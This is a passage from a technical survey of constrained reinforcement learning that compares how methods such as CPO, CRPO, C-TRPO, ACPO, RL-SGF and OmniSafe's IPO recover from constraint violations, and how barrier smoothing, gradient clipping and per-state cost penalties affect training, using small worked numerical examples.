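The exact range also matters because w may be far too large before clipping. In the published pseudocode, the gradient used to compute w lacks the factor 1/(1 − γ) that appears in the definition of g. With γ = 0.99, this would make w 10,000 times too large, unless the program omits the factor in both places. The threshold of δ/α holds only if the program treats the factor the same way in both.

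### An immediate weight with a cap, or a late one without

A smoothed barrier is the natural alternative to all of these methods because its slope, which Yang and colleagues treat as an implicit multiplier, is available from the first update. However, the slope can never exceed μ.

The running example, with θ starting at 1 and a step size of 0.1, gives the following results:

| Method | Furthest θ | Updates until θ ≤ 0 | Weight on arrival |
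|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed barrier, μ = 2 | no bound | never | – |
| Smoothed barrier, μ = 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain multiplier | 3.37 | 29 | 6.6 |
| CSPO, α = 0.85 | 1.97 | 30 | 3.9 |
| Multiplier with proportional term, β = 2 | 1.25 | approaches from outside | tends to 3 |

The barrier is clearly the best of these methods at bringing the policy back when μ is above λ*, but it is the only one that fails when μ is below λ*. If the reward were 30θ instead of 3θ, a barrier with μ = 5 would cap the penalty too low to ever bring the learner back. The plain multiplier would still do so in about 31 updates, although θ would first exceed 30. On a physical machine, a violation of 30 units could do its damage long before the weight is large enough to correct it.

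Yang and colleagues also object that a Lagrangian penalty has no effect as a policy approaches the limit from inside. This is true while λ is zero, as it usually is at the start. After a violation, however, λ stays positive for some time after the policy returns within the limit, and it penalizes cost equally on both sides. This delay can prevent a second violation, but it also drives a policy trained with the plain multiplier so far inside the limit. A barrier's slope, by contrast, falls as soon as the policy gains slack.

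When no policy can satisfy the constraint, the excess cost never reaches zero, so an uncapped λ rises for as long as training continues and reward gradually stops mattering. A smoothed barrier would instead settle on a compromise that trades reward against cost at the rate μ. In their analysis, Belouadah and colleagues assume that a policy with slack exists and cap λ, which brings back the question of how large the cap has to be.

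## The case for ignoring reward until the policy is safe again

Barriers, penalties and multipliers all weigh cost against reward, so an infeasible policy becomes feasible again only if the weight on cost is large enough. In the running example, a penalty slope of 2 is too small to offset a reward gradient of 3, and the violation grows until an adaptive multiplier is large enough. Some researchers therefore have the learner follow only the cost gradient while the policy is infeasible, and resume training for reward once the policy's cost is near or below the limit. This resembles the first phase of the barrier method, except that the learner can return to it whenever a violation occurs.

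### The recovery step of CPO

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, confines each update to a trust region. This is the set of policies close enough to the current one for its data to remain informative. CPO measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities. For a small parameter change x, the divergence is about ½xᵀHx, where the matrix H describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each parameter. The ordinary update solves

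maximise ∇J·x  subject to  g + ∇g·x ≤ 0  and  ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

When the policy is too far outside the limit, no x meets both conditions. CPO then drops reward and takes the step that lowers the predicted cost most:

x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹∇g,  with  s = ∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g

The square root scales the step to reach the edge of the trust region, where the predicted cost is lower by √(2δs). CPO uses this step only if g is larger than that amount, which means that even the best single update would leave the predicted cost above the limit.

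The size of the violation determines whether CPO takes a recovery step, but not how long the step is. CPO also doesn't require choosing a penalty slope. Multiplying all costs by ten leaves the step unchanged because the gradient's length cancels out.

In the running example, with reward 3θ and g = θ, setting H = 1 and δ = 0.045 limits each update to moving θ by at most 0.3. From θ = 1, recovery steps take the learner to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The limit is then less than one step away, so the ordinary update moves θ exactly to 0, where it stays. The path would be the same with a reward of 30θ. The drawback of a fixed step length is that larger violations take proportionally longer to correct, so starting from θ = 10 takes 34 updates.

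Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as a limiting case, since the ordinary update becomes the recovery step as the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to a point. Their pseudocode then shortens each proposed step until the estimated constraint holds. CPO takes a recovery step only when it estimates that no step in the trust region can meet the limit, so this test, read literally, would reject nearly every recovery step. A working program presumably accepts a step that lowers cost even if the limit is still exceeded.

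Later algorithms have kept the idea. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) gives each agent in a team its own recovery step. When its main problem has no solution, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) uses an update aimed solely at lowering the constraint value. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from CPO's local problem.

### Switching between reward and cost

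*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) introduces constraint-rectified policy optimization, an algorithm that estimates every cost at each iteration. If all the costs are within their limits plus a small tolerance η, it takes one step to raise reward. Otherwise it picks any violated constraint and takes one step to lower that cost. The steps can use any standard policy-optimisation method, and the initial policy need not satisfy the constraints.

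With plain gradient steps of size 0.1 and η = 0, the learner in the running example reaches the limit after ten updates, as in the barrier method's first phase. The next reward step moves it out to 0.3, and three cost steps bring it back. It repeats this cycle for the rest of training, so three of every four policies violate the constraint.

The ratio of cost steps to reward steps, three to one, equals the optimal multiplier λ* because the steps have to cancel over a full cycle. Switching therefore finds the right balance between reward and cost without anyone choosing a weight. The reward scale still matters, however. With a reward of 30θ, every reward step would overshoot the limit by 3 and need 30 cost steps to undo.

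CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. In the example, these policies are all at θ = 0, the best feasible point. For a version that uses natural policy gradients, which rescale each step by a matrix like H, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the reward shortfall and the violation that both shrink as 1/√T after T updates. The comparable bound they cite for the violation under a multiplier method shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4). Cutting the bound on the violation tenfold takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the multiplier method. But the CRPO result covers only the policy it returns, and an agent training on a real machine would also have to run the policies that failed the check.

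### C-TRPO's barrier and its recovery

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, try to make recovery rare. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the distance that defines the trust region. If the current policy has slack x and the new one would have slack y, the logarithmic version adds a multiple β of

x/y − 1 − log(x/y)

This grows to infinity as y falls to zero, so every policy in the region is safe. With β = 1 and δ = 0.045, an update near the limit can use up at most about a quarter of the slack. Because the objective itself contains no barrier, C-TRPO can approach the constrained optimum, whereas IPO's barrier keeps the policy some way inside the limit.

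The guarantee assumes exact costs, but in practice C-TRPO estimates them. An error can push the policy over the limit, where the new distance, like the log barrier, is undefined. C-TRPO then takes a step that minimises cost within an ordinary KL trust region, as Belouadah and colleagues also describe. Recovery therefore doesn't use the barrier, and far outside the limit C-TRPO behaves like CPO.

C-TRPO and CPO differ when the policy is close to the limit. C-TRPO ignores reward whenever the policy is infeasible, while CPO ignores it only when one update cannot remove the violation. In the running example, starting from θ = 0.1, C-TRPO takes a full cost step to −0.2, but CPO stops at 0.

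### Keeping part of the reward direction

Ignoring reward can sacrifice more of it than necessary. Suppose the example has a second parameter, so that the reward is 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ and the excess cost is θ₁. Raising θ₂ then increases the reward without adding cost. A cost-only step of length 0.3 lowers the cost by 0.3 and the reward by 0.9. A step of the same length that lowers θ₁ by 0.24 and raises θ₂ by 0.18 lowers the cost by 0.24 and leaves the reward unchanged. CSPO's partial correction is one way to keep reward in the update, and several other methods combine the reward and cost gradients directly.

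**ACPO.** Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, adapt CPO to limits on the average cost per step. Their recovery step is

x = −√(2δ) · [ t·H⁻¹∇g/√s + (1 − t)·H⁻¹∇J/√q ]

where q = ∇JᵀH⁻¹∇J and t is between 0 and 1. Setting t = 1 gives CPO's step. The stated purpose of the second term is to keep the new policy's reward close to the old one's, but the minus sign makes that term lower reward.

Agnihotri and colleagues also give a different reason for the reward term, and this one fits its sign. They say that in their environments, lowering reward is bound to lower violations. That is plausible when reward and cost rise together. If one rises as the other falls, the two terms partly cancel, and with t = 0.75 the step loses half its length. Across their test tasks, t = 0.75 and t = 1 did best, so the reward term brought no clear benefit.

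Projection-based CPO takes a reward step first and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the estimated limit. In the one-parameter example, it steps from θ = 1 to 1.3 and then projects back to 0, so a single update changes θ by more than three times as much as CPO allows. The correction therefore grows with the violation, but it relies on a linear estimate of cost far from where the learner made that estimate. Agnihotri and colleagues analyse such a projection and bound the change in policy by δ plus a term that grows with the square of the excess cost. Milosevic and colleagues say that projecting makes training more stable but holds back reward.

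*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* describes a more selective recovery rule for changing the action probabilities in the sampled data. If some change within the trust region reaches the safety limit without reducing predicted reward, the algorithm takes the reward-preserving change with the lowest constraint cost. Otherwise, it looks for the change that reaches the limit with the least harm to reward.

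In the two-parameter example, the first case applies at an excess of 0.2, and the step lowers θ₁ by 0.24 and raises θ₂ by 0.18. At an excess of 0.27, some loss of reward is unavoidable, so the second case applies. It gives the same step as CPO's ordinary update and lowers reward by about 0.29. When the excess is too large for any allowed step to reach the limit, neither case has a candidate step, so reducing cost alone is the natural fallback.

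**Gradient manipulation.** Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look at the angle between the direction that raises reward, r, and the direction that lowers cost, c. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, they add the two with fixed weights. If it is larger, they first remove from each vector the part that opposes the other:

r⁺ = r − (r·c/‖c‖²)c  and  c⁺ = c − (c·r/‖r‖²)r

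The update is a weighted sum of r⁺ and c⁺, and to first order it both raises reward and lowers cost. In the two-parameter example, however, the reward gradient is longer and dominates the sum, so with equal weights the cost falls very slowly.

When r and c point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero, so in the one-parameter example the combined update would leave the learner at θ = 1 permanently. Training can produce exact opposition even in a large network. A policy trained to convergence under too weak a penalty satisfies ∇J = φ′(g)·∇g, so its two directions are exactly opposed while it is still infeasible. Recovering from such a point requires giving up some reward, at least at first.

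Gu and colleagues argue that projection also gives an update at least as long as adding conflicting gradients does. This holds for gradients of equal length but not in general. In the one-parameter example with equal weights, adding the gradients gives an update of 1, while projecting them gives 0. In addition to the projections, their algorithm uses a slack mechanism that adjusts the emphasis on safety.

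**Safe gradient flow.** Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the mixture from the violation itself. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, stays as close as it can to the ordinary reward step while requiring the predicted excess cost to shrink at a rate set by a constant α. When the reward step alone does not meet this requirement, the update with step size h is

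x = h·(∇J − u∇g)/(1 + u),  with  1 + u = ‖∇J + ∇g‖ / √(‖∇g‖² − 2αg)

RL-SGF recomputes u, which acts as a multiplier, at each update, so it responds to the violation without delay. As the violation grows, u rises and the step shifts towards reducing cost, until at g = ‖∇g‖²/(2α) it is aimed only at reducing cost. Beyond this point, the square root is undefined and the update has no solution.

In the one-parameter example with α = 0.4 and h = 0.1, the update exists up to θ = 1.25. A learner at θ = 1 moves to about 0.945 and then approaches the limit from outside, eventually removing about 4% of the excess per update. The reward gradient does not affect this speed. Lowering α to 0.1 would extend the range to θ = 5 but slow the final approach to about 1% per update.

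Mestres and colleagues designed RL-SGF mainly for policies that start out safe. With enough sampled runs, it keeps these policies safe with any chosen probability. When a policy violates a constraint, they can guarantee that the next policy is safe only if the violation is small.

The table compares directions in the two-parameter example at θ₁ = 1, with every step rescaled to length 0.3:

| Method | Change in excess cost | Change in reward |
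|---|---|---|
| CPO or C-TRPO recovery | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| ACPO, t = 0.75 | −0.29 | −1.14 |
| Cost reduction with reward held constant | −0.24 | 0 |
| RL-SGF, α = 0.4 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Projected gradients, equal weights | −0.04 | +1.06 |

RL-SGF does well here, achieving nine-tenths of CPO's cost reduction while losing only about a third as much reward. Without the rescaling, though, its step would be only a quarter as long.

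### Lost reward and repeated switching

Defenders of cost-only steps can answer that much of the lost reward was never available to a safe policy. In the one-parameter example, the reward must fall from 3 to 0 under any method. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* adds that trust regions keep updates small, so a policy that has just crossed the limit is easy to recover. This argument is good for small violations but weaker for a random initial policy well outside the limit, which may need many steps, each discarding reward it could have kept.

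The objection to switching between reward and cost updates is harder to dismiss. Gu and colleagues argue that a cost update can undo the gain from the previous reward update, and vice versa. Milosevic and colleagues report that CPO also tends to oscillate around the limit. They attribute this to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint affecting the update only when the policy is close to the boundary.

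Xu and colleagues reply that multipliers suffer more from this problem, because a multiplier keeps pushing cost down long after the constraint holds again. They also report that CRPO performs well over a wide range of tolerances. But changing the tolerance only moves the cycle. With η = 0.1 in the running example, θ would cycle between 0.4 and 0.1, and every policy would violate the original limit.

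Using two thresholds helps more. If the CRPO learner, once infeasible, lowers cost until θ = −0.3 before returning to improving reward, three of every eight policies violate the constraint instead of three of every four. The average θ falls from 0.15 to 0. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* adds a switching mechanism for the same purpose, modelled on bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between two extreme settings.

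### Several constraints and unreliable gradients

The recovery formulas of CPO and ACPO handle one constraint. CRPO accepts any number, but lowering one cost can raise another. Suppose two constraints are violated by 1 each, with cost gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient lowers the first cost by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.08. A step against the second gradient lowers the second cost by 0.1 and raises the first by 0.08, so the two steps together lower each cost by only 0.02. Two steps of the same length against the sum of the gradients would lower both costs about three times as fast.

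If no policy can satisfy all the constraints, CRPO may never take another reward step. It also has no policy to return unless one falls within the tolerance.

Noise in the cost gradient matters more once reward no longer contributes to the update. CPO divides the estimated gradient by its own length, so it takes a full-sized step however noisy the estimate is. In the CSPO example, the true gradient has length 1 and the noisy estimate has length about 3.2, so only about a third of the step would go in the right direction. With a maximum step of 0.3, CPO would predict a fall in cost of 0.95, but the actual fall would typically be about 0.095.

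The same error can lead CPO to treat a distant limit as within reach and start optimizing reward again too early. Achiam and colleagues had a related problem with their more complex robots. One setting of the advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They fixed this by giving less weight to costs that came long after an action.

They also made the cost more informative. They trained a second network to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added that probability to the cost used by CPO. The agent then receives a signal before it reaches danger, which smooths out rare and sudden costs. Because the predicted risk also counts towards the limit, the agent keeps a margin of safety. In their tests, adding the predicted risk generally improved compliance with the original limit, though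 CPO came close to satisfying the limit without it.

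## Whether clipping removes the signal that smoothing preserves

The plain log barrier needs some repair before it can train an infeasible policy, and capping it looks like the easiest one. In the CSAC-LB preprint, Zhang and colleagues argue against this, because clipping stops the gradient when a violation occurs, and use the smoothed barrier instead. Whether they are right depends on what the program clips. Programmers use the word for several operations, which change different parts of the update ∇J − φ′(g)·∇g:

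| Operation | What the program caps | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | the penalty φ(g) | the penalty slope is zero above the cap |
| Slope clipping | the penalty slope φ′(g) | the weight on cost has a maximum |
| Ratio clipping | the change in each sampled action's probability | the cost gradient loses some samples |
| Gradient-norm clipping | the length of the whole update | reward and cost shrink together |
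| Elementwise clipping | each entry of the whole update | the direction may change |

Ray, a library for large-scale machine learning, offers "value", "norm" and "global_norm" as modes of gradient clipping. "Value" here does not refer to the value of a penalty, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Capping the penalty's value

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a log barrier capped at 10. Where the cap applies, the barrier's slope is zero, so the cost gradient contributes nothing to the update.

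Capping the penalty at 10 hardly matters inside the limit, because the barrier reaches 10 only when the slack has shrunk to e^(−10μ), which is about 0.00005 for μ = 1. Outside the limit, the logarithm is undefined. A program that treats the penalty there as infinite and then caps it gives every infeasible policy the same penalty of 10, which has zero gradient. In the running example, with reward 3θ, excess cost g = θ and a step size of 0.1, a learner at θ = 1 therefore moves to 1.3, exactly as it would with no penalty.

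A programmer can produce the same flat region by accident. Usmanova and colleagues set a minimum for the measured slack in the slope formula, which keeps the slope positive when a policy violates the constraint. If a program instead applies the minimum inside the logarithm and then differentiates, the penalty is constant for all infeasible policies, so its slope is zero.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against ReLU, yet CSAC-LB contains one. The effect of a ReLU depends on where it is flat, because it gives no gradient there. The ReLU in CSAC-LB is flat for actions within the limit, which need no correction, whereas a ReLU that keeps the slack from going negative is flat for violations.

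A cap does less harm when the learner never differentiates the penalty. Some methods instead subtract the penalty from the reward at each step and compare sampled outcomes. If one action leads to a capped penalty of 10 and another to a penalty of 2, the learner still favours the second action because its penalty is 8 lower. The signal disappears only when every sampled outcome is above the cap.

### The smoothed barrier has a clipped slope

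For a feasible policy, the slope of the log barrier is −1/(μg). If a program caps this slope at μ, the cap takes effect when the slack, −g, is less than 1/μ². The barrier has no slope at or beyond the constraint limit, so we assume the program keeps using μ there.

The resulting penalty follows the logarithm until the slack falls to 1/μ², then continues from the same value with a constant slope of μ, even beyond the constraint limit. This is the same as the extension of Kervadec and colleagues, so the smoothed barrier is the log barrier with its slope clipped at μ.

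The slope must be held at μ for infeasible policies. Taking the smaller of μ and −1/(μg) would still push them outwards, because −1/(μg) is negative for those policies and so always below μ.

The cap can be set separately from μ. With a cap of M, the straight line begins at a slack of 1/(μM), so a designer can combine a sharp barrier inside the limit with a moderate slope outside it. With μ = 20 and M = 5, a learner at θ = 0.01 moves inwards by 0.2 per update, whereas the ordinary smoothed barrier with μ = 20 would move it by 1.7. M must still exceed the optimal multiplier λ*, which is 3 here.

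Smoothing is a form of clipping that applies to the slope of each constraint's penalty separately, before the program adds the reward. It doesn't change the reward gradient or the other constraints.

### IPO in OmniSafe

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, clips the slope in its version of IPO. The program never computes a logarithm. It computes a weight

w = κ / (d − J_C + 10⁻⁸)

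where J_C is the average episode cost, d is the limit and κ plays the part of 1/μ. Apart from the tiny constant, which prevents division by zero, this is the slope of the log barrier. If w is negative, as it is beyond the limit, or larger than a setting called penalty_max, the program replaces it with penalty_max. PPO then trains on the combined advantage (A − wA_C)/(1 + w).

The weight therefore has the correct sign for every infeasible policy. When penalty_max equals 1/κ, the weight matches the slope of the smoothed barrier. This rule fills the gap in Liu and colleagues' pseudocode, and the development version of OmniSafe also includes the rule.

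Belouadah and colleagues ran their baselines, including IPO, in OmniSafe. They describe IPO as requiring a feasible start, which is true of the original algorithm but not of OmniSafe's implementation. Unless they changed the code, they tested a kind of smoothed barrier, so a missing gradient beyond the constraint limit can't explain why IPO does worse than another method.

The slope could still be too small. Belouadah and colleagues give IPO a "penalty factor" of 10, which could mean either penalty_max or κ. If it is penalty_max, cost gets ten times the weight of reward whenever the policy is infeasible. If it is κ, the barrier is very soft. With their limit of 25, cost would get 0.4 times the weight of reward even when the policy incurs no cost, and its weight beyond the limit would depend on the value of penalty_max.

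OmniSafe's version also recovers more slowly than a smoothed barrier with the same maximum slope, because it divides the update by 1 + w. In the running example, a weight of w = 5 gives an update direction of (3 − 5)/6, about −0.33, instead of −2. The learner therefore needs 30 updates instead of 5 to return from θ = 1.

The weight also responds with a delay, because OmniSafe averages the episode cost over the last 50 episodes. Belouadah and colleagues use 20,000 steps per iteration. With episodes of 1,000 steps, each iteration adds 20 episodes, so the average covers two and a half iterations. The weight can therefore stay at its maximum after the policy has returned within the limit, or rise late after a new violation, much as a multiplier does.

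### Clipping the length of the whole gradient

Gradient-norm clipping acts later, multiplying a gradient v by M/‖v‖ if its length exceeds a maximum M. OpenDILab's *PyTorch implementation of grad_clip_norm* explains that the length is computed over all the network's gradients together, as if they formed a single vector. When this option is on, OmniSafe clips after combining reward and cost, so both shrink by the same factor, and an update that would have lowered cost still does, to first order.

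Clipping prevents some of the barrier's worst jumps. With μ = 20 and θ = −0.001, the plain log barrier sends the learner to −4.7, but with the gradient length capped at 1, the learner moves only to about −0.1.

Norm clipping doesn't help when the barrier is undefined. If one entry of the gradient is undefined, so is the gradient's length, and scaling by that length makes every entry undefined. TorchOpt, a library of optimisation tools, has an option to raise an error in this case, but it is off by default, so the undefined values can spread unnoticed into the network's parameters. If a program instead uses the formula −1/(μg) outside the limit, it gets a finite number with the wrong sign, and norm clipping preserves the wrong direction.

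When the barrier term is very large, shortening the combined gradient also shrinks the reward's contribution. In the two-parameter example, the reward is 3θ₁ + 4θ₂ and the excess cost is θ₁. At θ₁ = −0.001 with μ = 20, the combined gradient is (−47, 4), which becomes about (−1.00, 0.08) when shortened to length 1. Capping the penalty slope at 5 first would make the combined gradient (−2, 4), or about (−0.45, 0.89) after shortening, so the learner would increase θ₂ more than ten times as fast.

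Norm clipping preserves the direction of each update but can change the direction of their average. Suppose a smoothed barrier with slope 5 acts on the one-parameter example, but costly events are so rare that one batch in ten gives a cost gradient of 10 and the other nine give 0. The average cost gradient is still the correct value of 1. Without clipping, nine updates have a gradient of 3 and one has 3 − 50 = −47, so the average is −2 and the learner returns to the limit. With a maximum length of 1, the nine gradients become 1 and the other becomes −1. The average is now 0.8, so the learner moves outwards even though the barrier is steep enough. Larger batches reduce this problem because each is more likely to contain a costly event.

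Discarding long gradients, as OpenDILab's *PyTorch implementation of grad_ignore_norm_ and grad_ignore_value_* does, is worse than clipping them. With a threshold of 5, it would discard exactly the batches that contain information about cost, so only reward would train the policy.

Elementwise clipping can make a single update raise the cost it would otherwise have lowered. For example, if the cost gradient is (1, 2), a step along (−5, 2) lowers cost. Clipping each entry to the range from −1 to 1 changes the step to (−1, 1), which raises cost.

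### Ratio clipping in PPO

PPO's own clipping changes the cost gradient itself. Let p be the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. In CSPO, each action contributes the larger of two quantities to the cost objective, which the learner tries to lower:

max( pA_C, clip(p, 0.8, 1.2)·A_C )

Here clip(p, 0.8, 1.2) restricts p to that range. Consider an unsafe action with a cost advantage of 2:

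| p | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Contribution | Slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

If an update makes the unsafe action more likely, the gradient pushes its probability back down. Once the action is 20% less likely, its gradient becomes zero. The next iteration collects new data and resets the probability ratio p to 1, so ratio clipping slows recovery without preventing it. At 20% per iteration, reducing an action's probability from 50% to below 5% takes 11 iterations. The actual number varies because a step can take p below 0.8 and training on other actions also changes p.

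The cost gradient can reach zero within an iteration while the predicted violation is still large. Clipping lets each sample's term in the average fall by at most 0.2 times the size of its cost advantage. CSPO divides that average by 1 − γ to predict the excess cost, so with γ = 0.99 the predicted excess can fall by at most 20 times the mean size of the cost advantages. If that mean is 0.1 and the policy exceeds the limit by 10, the predicted excess is still 8 once every sample is clipped, and the penalty has no effect on the policy because its positive slope multiplies a cost gradient of zero.

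The effect of clipping depends largely on whether reward and cost share a clip. CSPO clips them separately. Suppose the unsafe action also has a reward advantage of 1. Once p drops below 0.8, the cost term is flat, but the reward term still pushes p up. OmniSafe's IPO applies a single clip to the combined advantage, which is (1 − 10)/6 = −1.5 when w = 5, so both terms stop affecting p once it drops below 0.8.

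OmniSafe's version of P3O leaves the cost ratio unclipped, so the cost gradient can last until the predicted excess reaches zero or the iteration ends. This allows a larger correction per iteration, but it relies on data collected before the policy changed. OmniSafe also adds P3O's cost loss to the reward loss before any norm clipping, so a large weight on the cost loss, such as the 20 that Belouadah and colleagues use, can crowd out reward as described above.

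### When the cost gradient is flat

A policy can also get stuck because the cost gradient is zero or close to it, in which case no penalty shape helps.

Soft actor-critic usually keeps actions between −1 and 1 by passing the network's output u through tanh(u). The derivative of tanh is 1 at u = 0 but only about 0.01 at u = 3 and 0.0002 at u = 5. Suppose a robot drives into a hazard at 99.5% of full speed because u = 3. A penalty slope of 2 then has the same effect on u as a slope of 0.02 would have at u = 0. The reward gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between reward and penalty doesn't change, but the robot learns very slowly from both. The algorithm's bonus for varied actions helps somewhat by discouraging policies whose actions all lie at one extreme.

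PPO doesn't differentiate through the action, but it can have a similar problem. If the environment clips actions at 1 and the policy samples values around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, practically every action has the same effect. The sampled costs then contain no information about which way to move.

CSAC-LB finds the direction that lowers cost by differentiating its cost critic with respect to the action. If the critic predicts a cost of 20 for every action in some state, the penalty is high and its slope is at the maximum, but the critic's slope is zero, so the product of the two slopes is also zero. The journal version by Zhang and colleagues uses the higher of two critics' estimates, so the gradient comes only from the higher critic. If that critic is flat, a useful gradient in the other is lost.

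A critic may be flat because its training data contain no safe actions in similar states, or because its internal units have saturated. Belouadah and colleagues use tanh units in all their networks, and these flatten for extreme inputs just as squashed actions do. A flat critic may also be accurate, because once a collision is inevitable, every action leads to the same cost. The learner then has to change the agent's earlier actions.

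Suppose an episode has a binary cost of 1 if the robot ever touches a hazard and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0.1. If the robot touches a hazard in all 20 sampled episodes, the average cost is 1 and g is 0.9. Every episode has the same cost, so comparing them gives cost advantages of zero and a cost gradient of zero. The value of g shows that the policy is infeasible but not how to change it, and reward alone determines the update.

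One safe episode in the batch restores the signal, though a signal based on one episode is noisy. If the policy avoids hazards in 1% of its episodes, a batch of 20 has about an 82% chance of containing no safe episode, and a batch of 100 still has about a 37% chance. Costs that are binary at each step, like those in the PointGoal task that Zhang and colleagues use, are less of a problem because episodes can differ in the number of costly steps.

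### What dense costs, rescaling and Adam can change

A dense cost measures how bad a violation is, so it can provide a gradient even when every episode violates the constraint. In the walking task of Zhang and colleagues, a four-legged robot has to keep its speed between 80% and 120% of a target. With a target of 0.375 m/s, the lower bound is 0.3 m/s. The cost is 0.2 at 0.1 m/s and 0.1 at 0.2 m/s, so each small increase in speed toward the lower bound reduces the cost.

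Making the cost dense changes the constraint. One step at 0.1 m/s counts as much as two steps at 0.2 m/s, whereas a binary cost would count only the number of steps outside the range. A dense cost can also contain a jump, such as the 10 added for a fall in the same task. If the robot fell in every sampled episode, differences in speed would still provide a gradient, but it might not point towards staying upright.

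Rescaling can strengthen a weak cost gradient, but an estimated gradient of exactly zero stays zero. Multiplying all costs and the limit by ten makes both the cost gradient and its noise ten times as large. If only small critic errors distinguish the sampled actions, dividing their advantages by the standard deviation makes those errors as large as a real cost signal. CSPO's division by the squared gradient length has the same weakness.

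Belouadah et al. and Liu et al. both suggest Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If saturation shrinks the reward and cost gradients alike by a factor of 100, Adam restores most of the lost learning speed once its averages have adjusted. For the same reason, it largely cancels OmniSafe's division by 1 + w while w is steady.

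Adam can't change the balance between reward and cost in a single parameter, because it receives only their sum. So in the running example, a penalty slope below λ* is still too small. If the cost gradient is zero, Adam takes full-sized steps towards reward. Adam also can't undo the harm of norm clipping when costs are rare. In the example with one costly batch in ten, Adam without clipping moves the learner inwards on average, because it averages the gradients before dividing. If norm clipping comes first, Adam receives nine gradients of 1 for each gradient of −1 and moves the learner outwards.

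An unclipped barrier can shrink Adam's steps long after the policy has moved away from the limit. With μ = 20 and a slack of 0.00001, the barrier's slope is 5,000. Under Adam's usual settings, one such gradient raises the running average of squared gradients to about 25,000. Later reward gradients of 3 then produce steps about 2% of their normal size, and the average takes roughly 700 updates to halve. The smoothed barrier prevents this by capping the slope, which is a practical reason to use it even when the policy never crosses the limit.

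### An experiment to separate smoothing from clipping

Zhang and colleagues support their case against value clipping with an argument and a drawing of the capped barrier. In simulation, they compare CSAC-LB with three methods: soft actor-critic with a fixed reward of −30 for a violation, SAC-Lagrangian, and a variant of SAC-Lagrangian that constrains the worst outcomes instead of the average. None of these uses a barrier, so the comparison can't show what smoothing a barrier adds over clipping it. The IPO baseline of Belouadah and colleagues can't show this either if its slope was already clipped.

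A direct test would start every run from the same saved infeasible policy, with the same critics and optimiser state. All runs would use the same log barrier while the slack is at least 1/μ². Below that, some runs would hold the penalty's value constant and others its slope. Each version would run with and without norm clipping, on binary and dense costs, and with μ both above and below a rough estimate of λ*.

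The experimenter should record the penalty slope, the length of the cost gradient and the angle between the update and the direction that lowers cost. If recovery depends on the penalty slope, runs with a constant penalty should behave like runs with no penalty, and runs with a constant slope should recover only when that slope is steep enough. Both should fail in the same way when the cost gradient is close to zero. If runs with a constant penalty recovered as often as the others, something other than the barrier would be bringing the policy back, such as a reward gradient that happens to lower cost.

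## Whether to penalise average cost or the cost of each state

A penalty with a suitable slope can still act on the wrong quantity. IPO, P3O and CSPO apply the penalty to the policy's average cost, so one slope covers every state. CSAC-LB applies it to the cost critic's estimate Q_C(s,a) for each sampled state and action, and averages afterwards. This puts the slope inside the average:

- penalty on average cost: φ′(g) · ∇g
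- penalty on each state: E[ φ′(Q_C(s,a) − d) · ∇Q_C(s,a) ]

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent is equally often in two states, whose expected future costs are 4 and 14. The average cost is 9, which is within the limit, so an exterior penalty on the average is zero and has zero gradient. A per-state penalty is also zero in the first state, but it pushes cost down in the second, where the cost exceeds the limit by 4. A log barrier on the average would have a nonzero gradient at g = −1 (an average cost 1 below the limit), but it would weigh cost equally in both states.

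In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object to limits on average cost for this reason, and also because such limits don't show which states are unsafe.

### Why averaging per-state penalties is never laxer

The hinge, the smoothed barrier and CSAC-LB's penalty are all convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below the curve. For any convex penalty, Jensen's inequality gives

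φ(average excess) ≤ average of φ(excess)

when both averages cover the same states. The table shows this for a hinge with slope 4 and a limit of 10:

| Expected costs of the two states | Average excess | Penalty on the average | Average of per-state penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 14 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 and 20 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

Ma and colleagues prove that if each starting state is safe under at least one policy, then any policy that meets the limit from every starting state also meets it on average. They also prove, under restrictive assumptions, that the best policy under per-state limits earns at least as much reward as the best one under an average limit. But the first result implies that the best policy under per-state limits cannot earn more, so both results can hold only when the two policies earn equal reward.

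A higher penalty does not always produce a larger correction. Suppose the policy is in the last row of the table, and removing one unit of cost loses 1 unit of reward in the first state and 5 in the second. If the penalty is on the average cost, the learner lowers the first state's cost from 4 to 0, because the penalty's slope of 4 exceeds the 1 unit of reward lost. The average is then exactly 10, but the second state still has an expected cost of 20, twice the limit.

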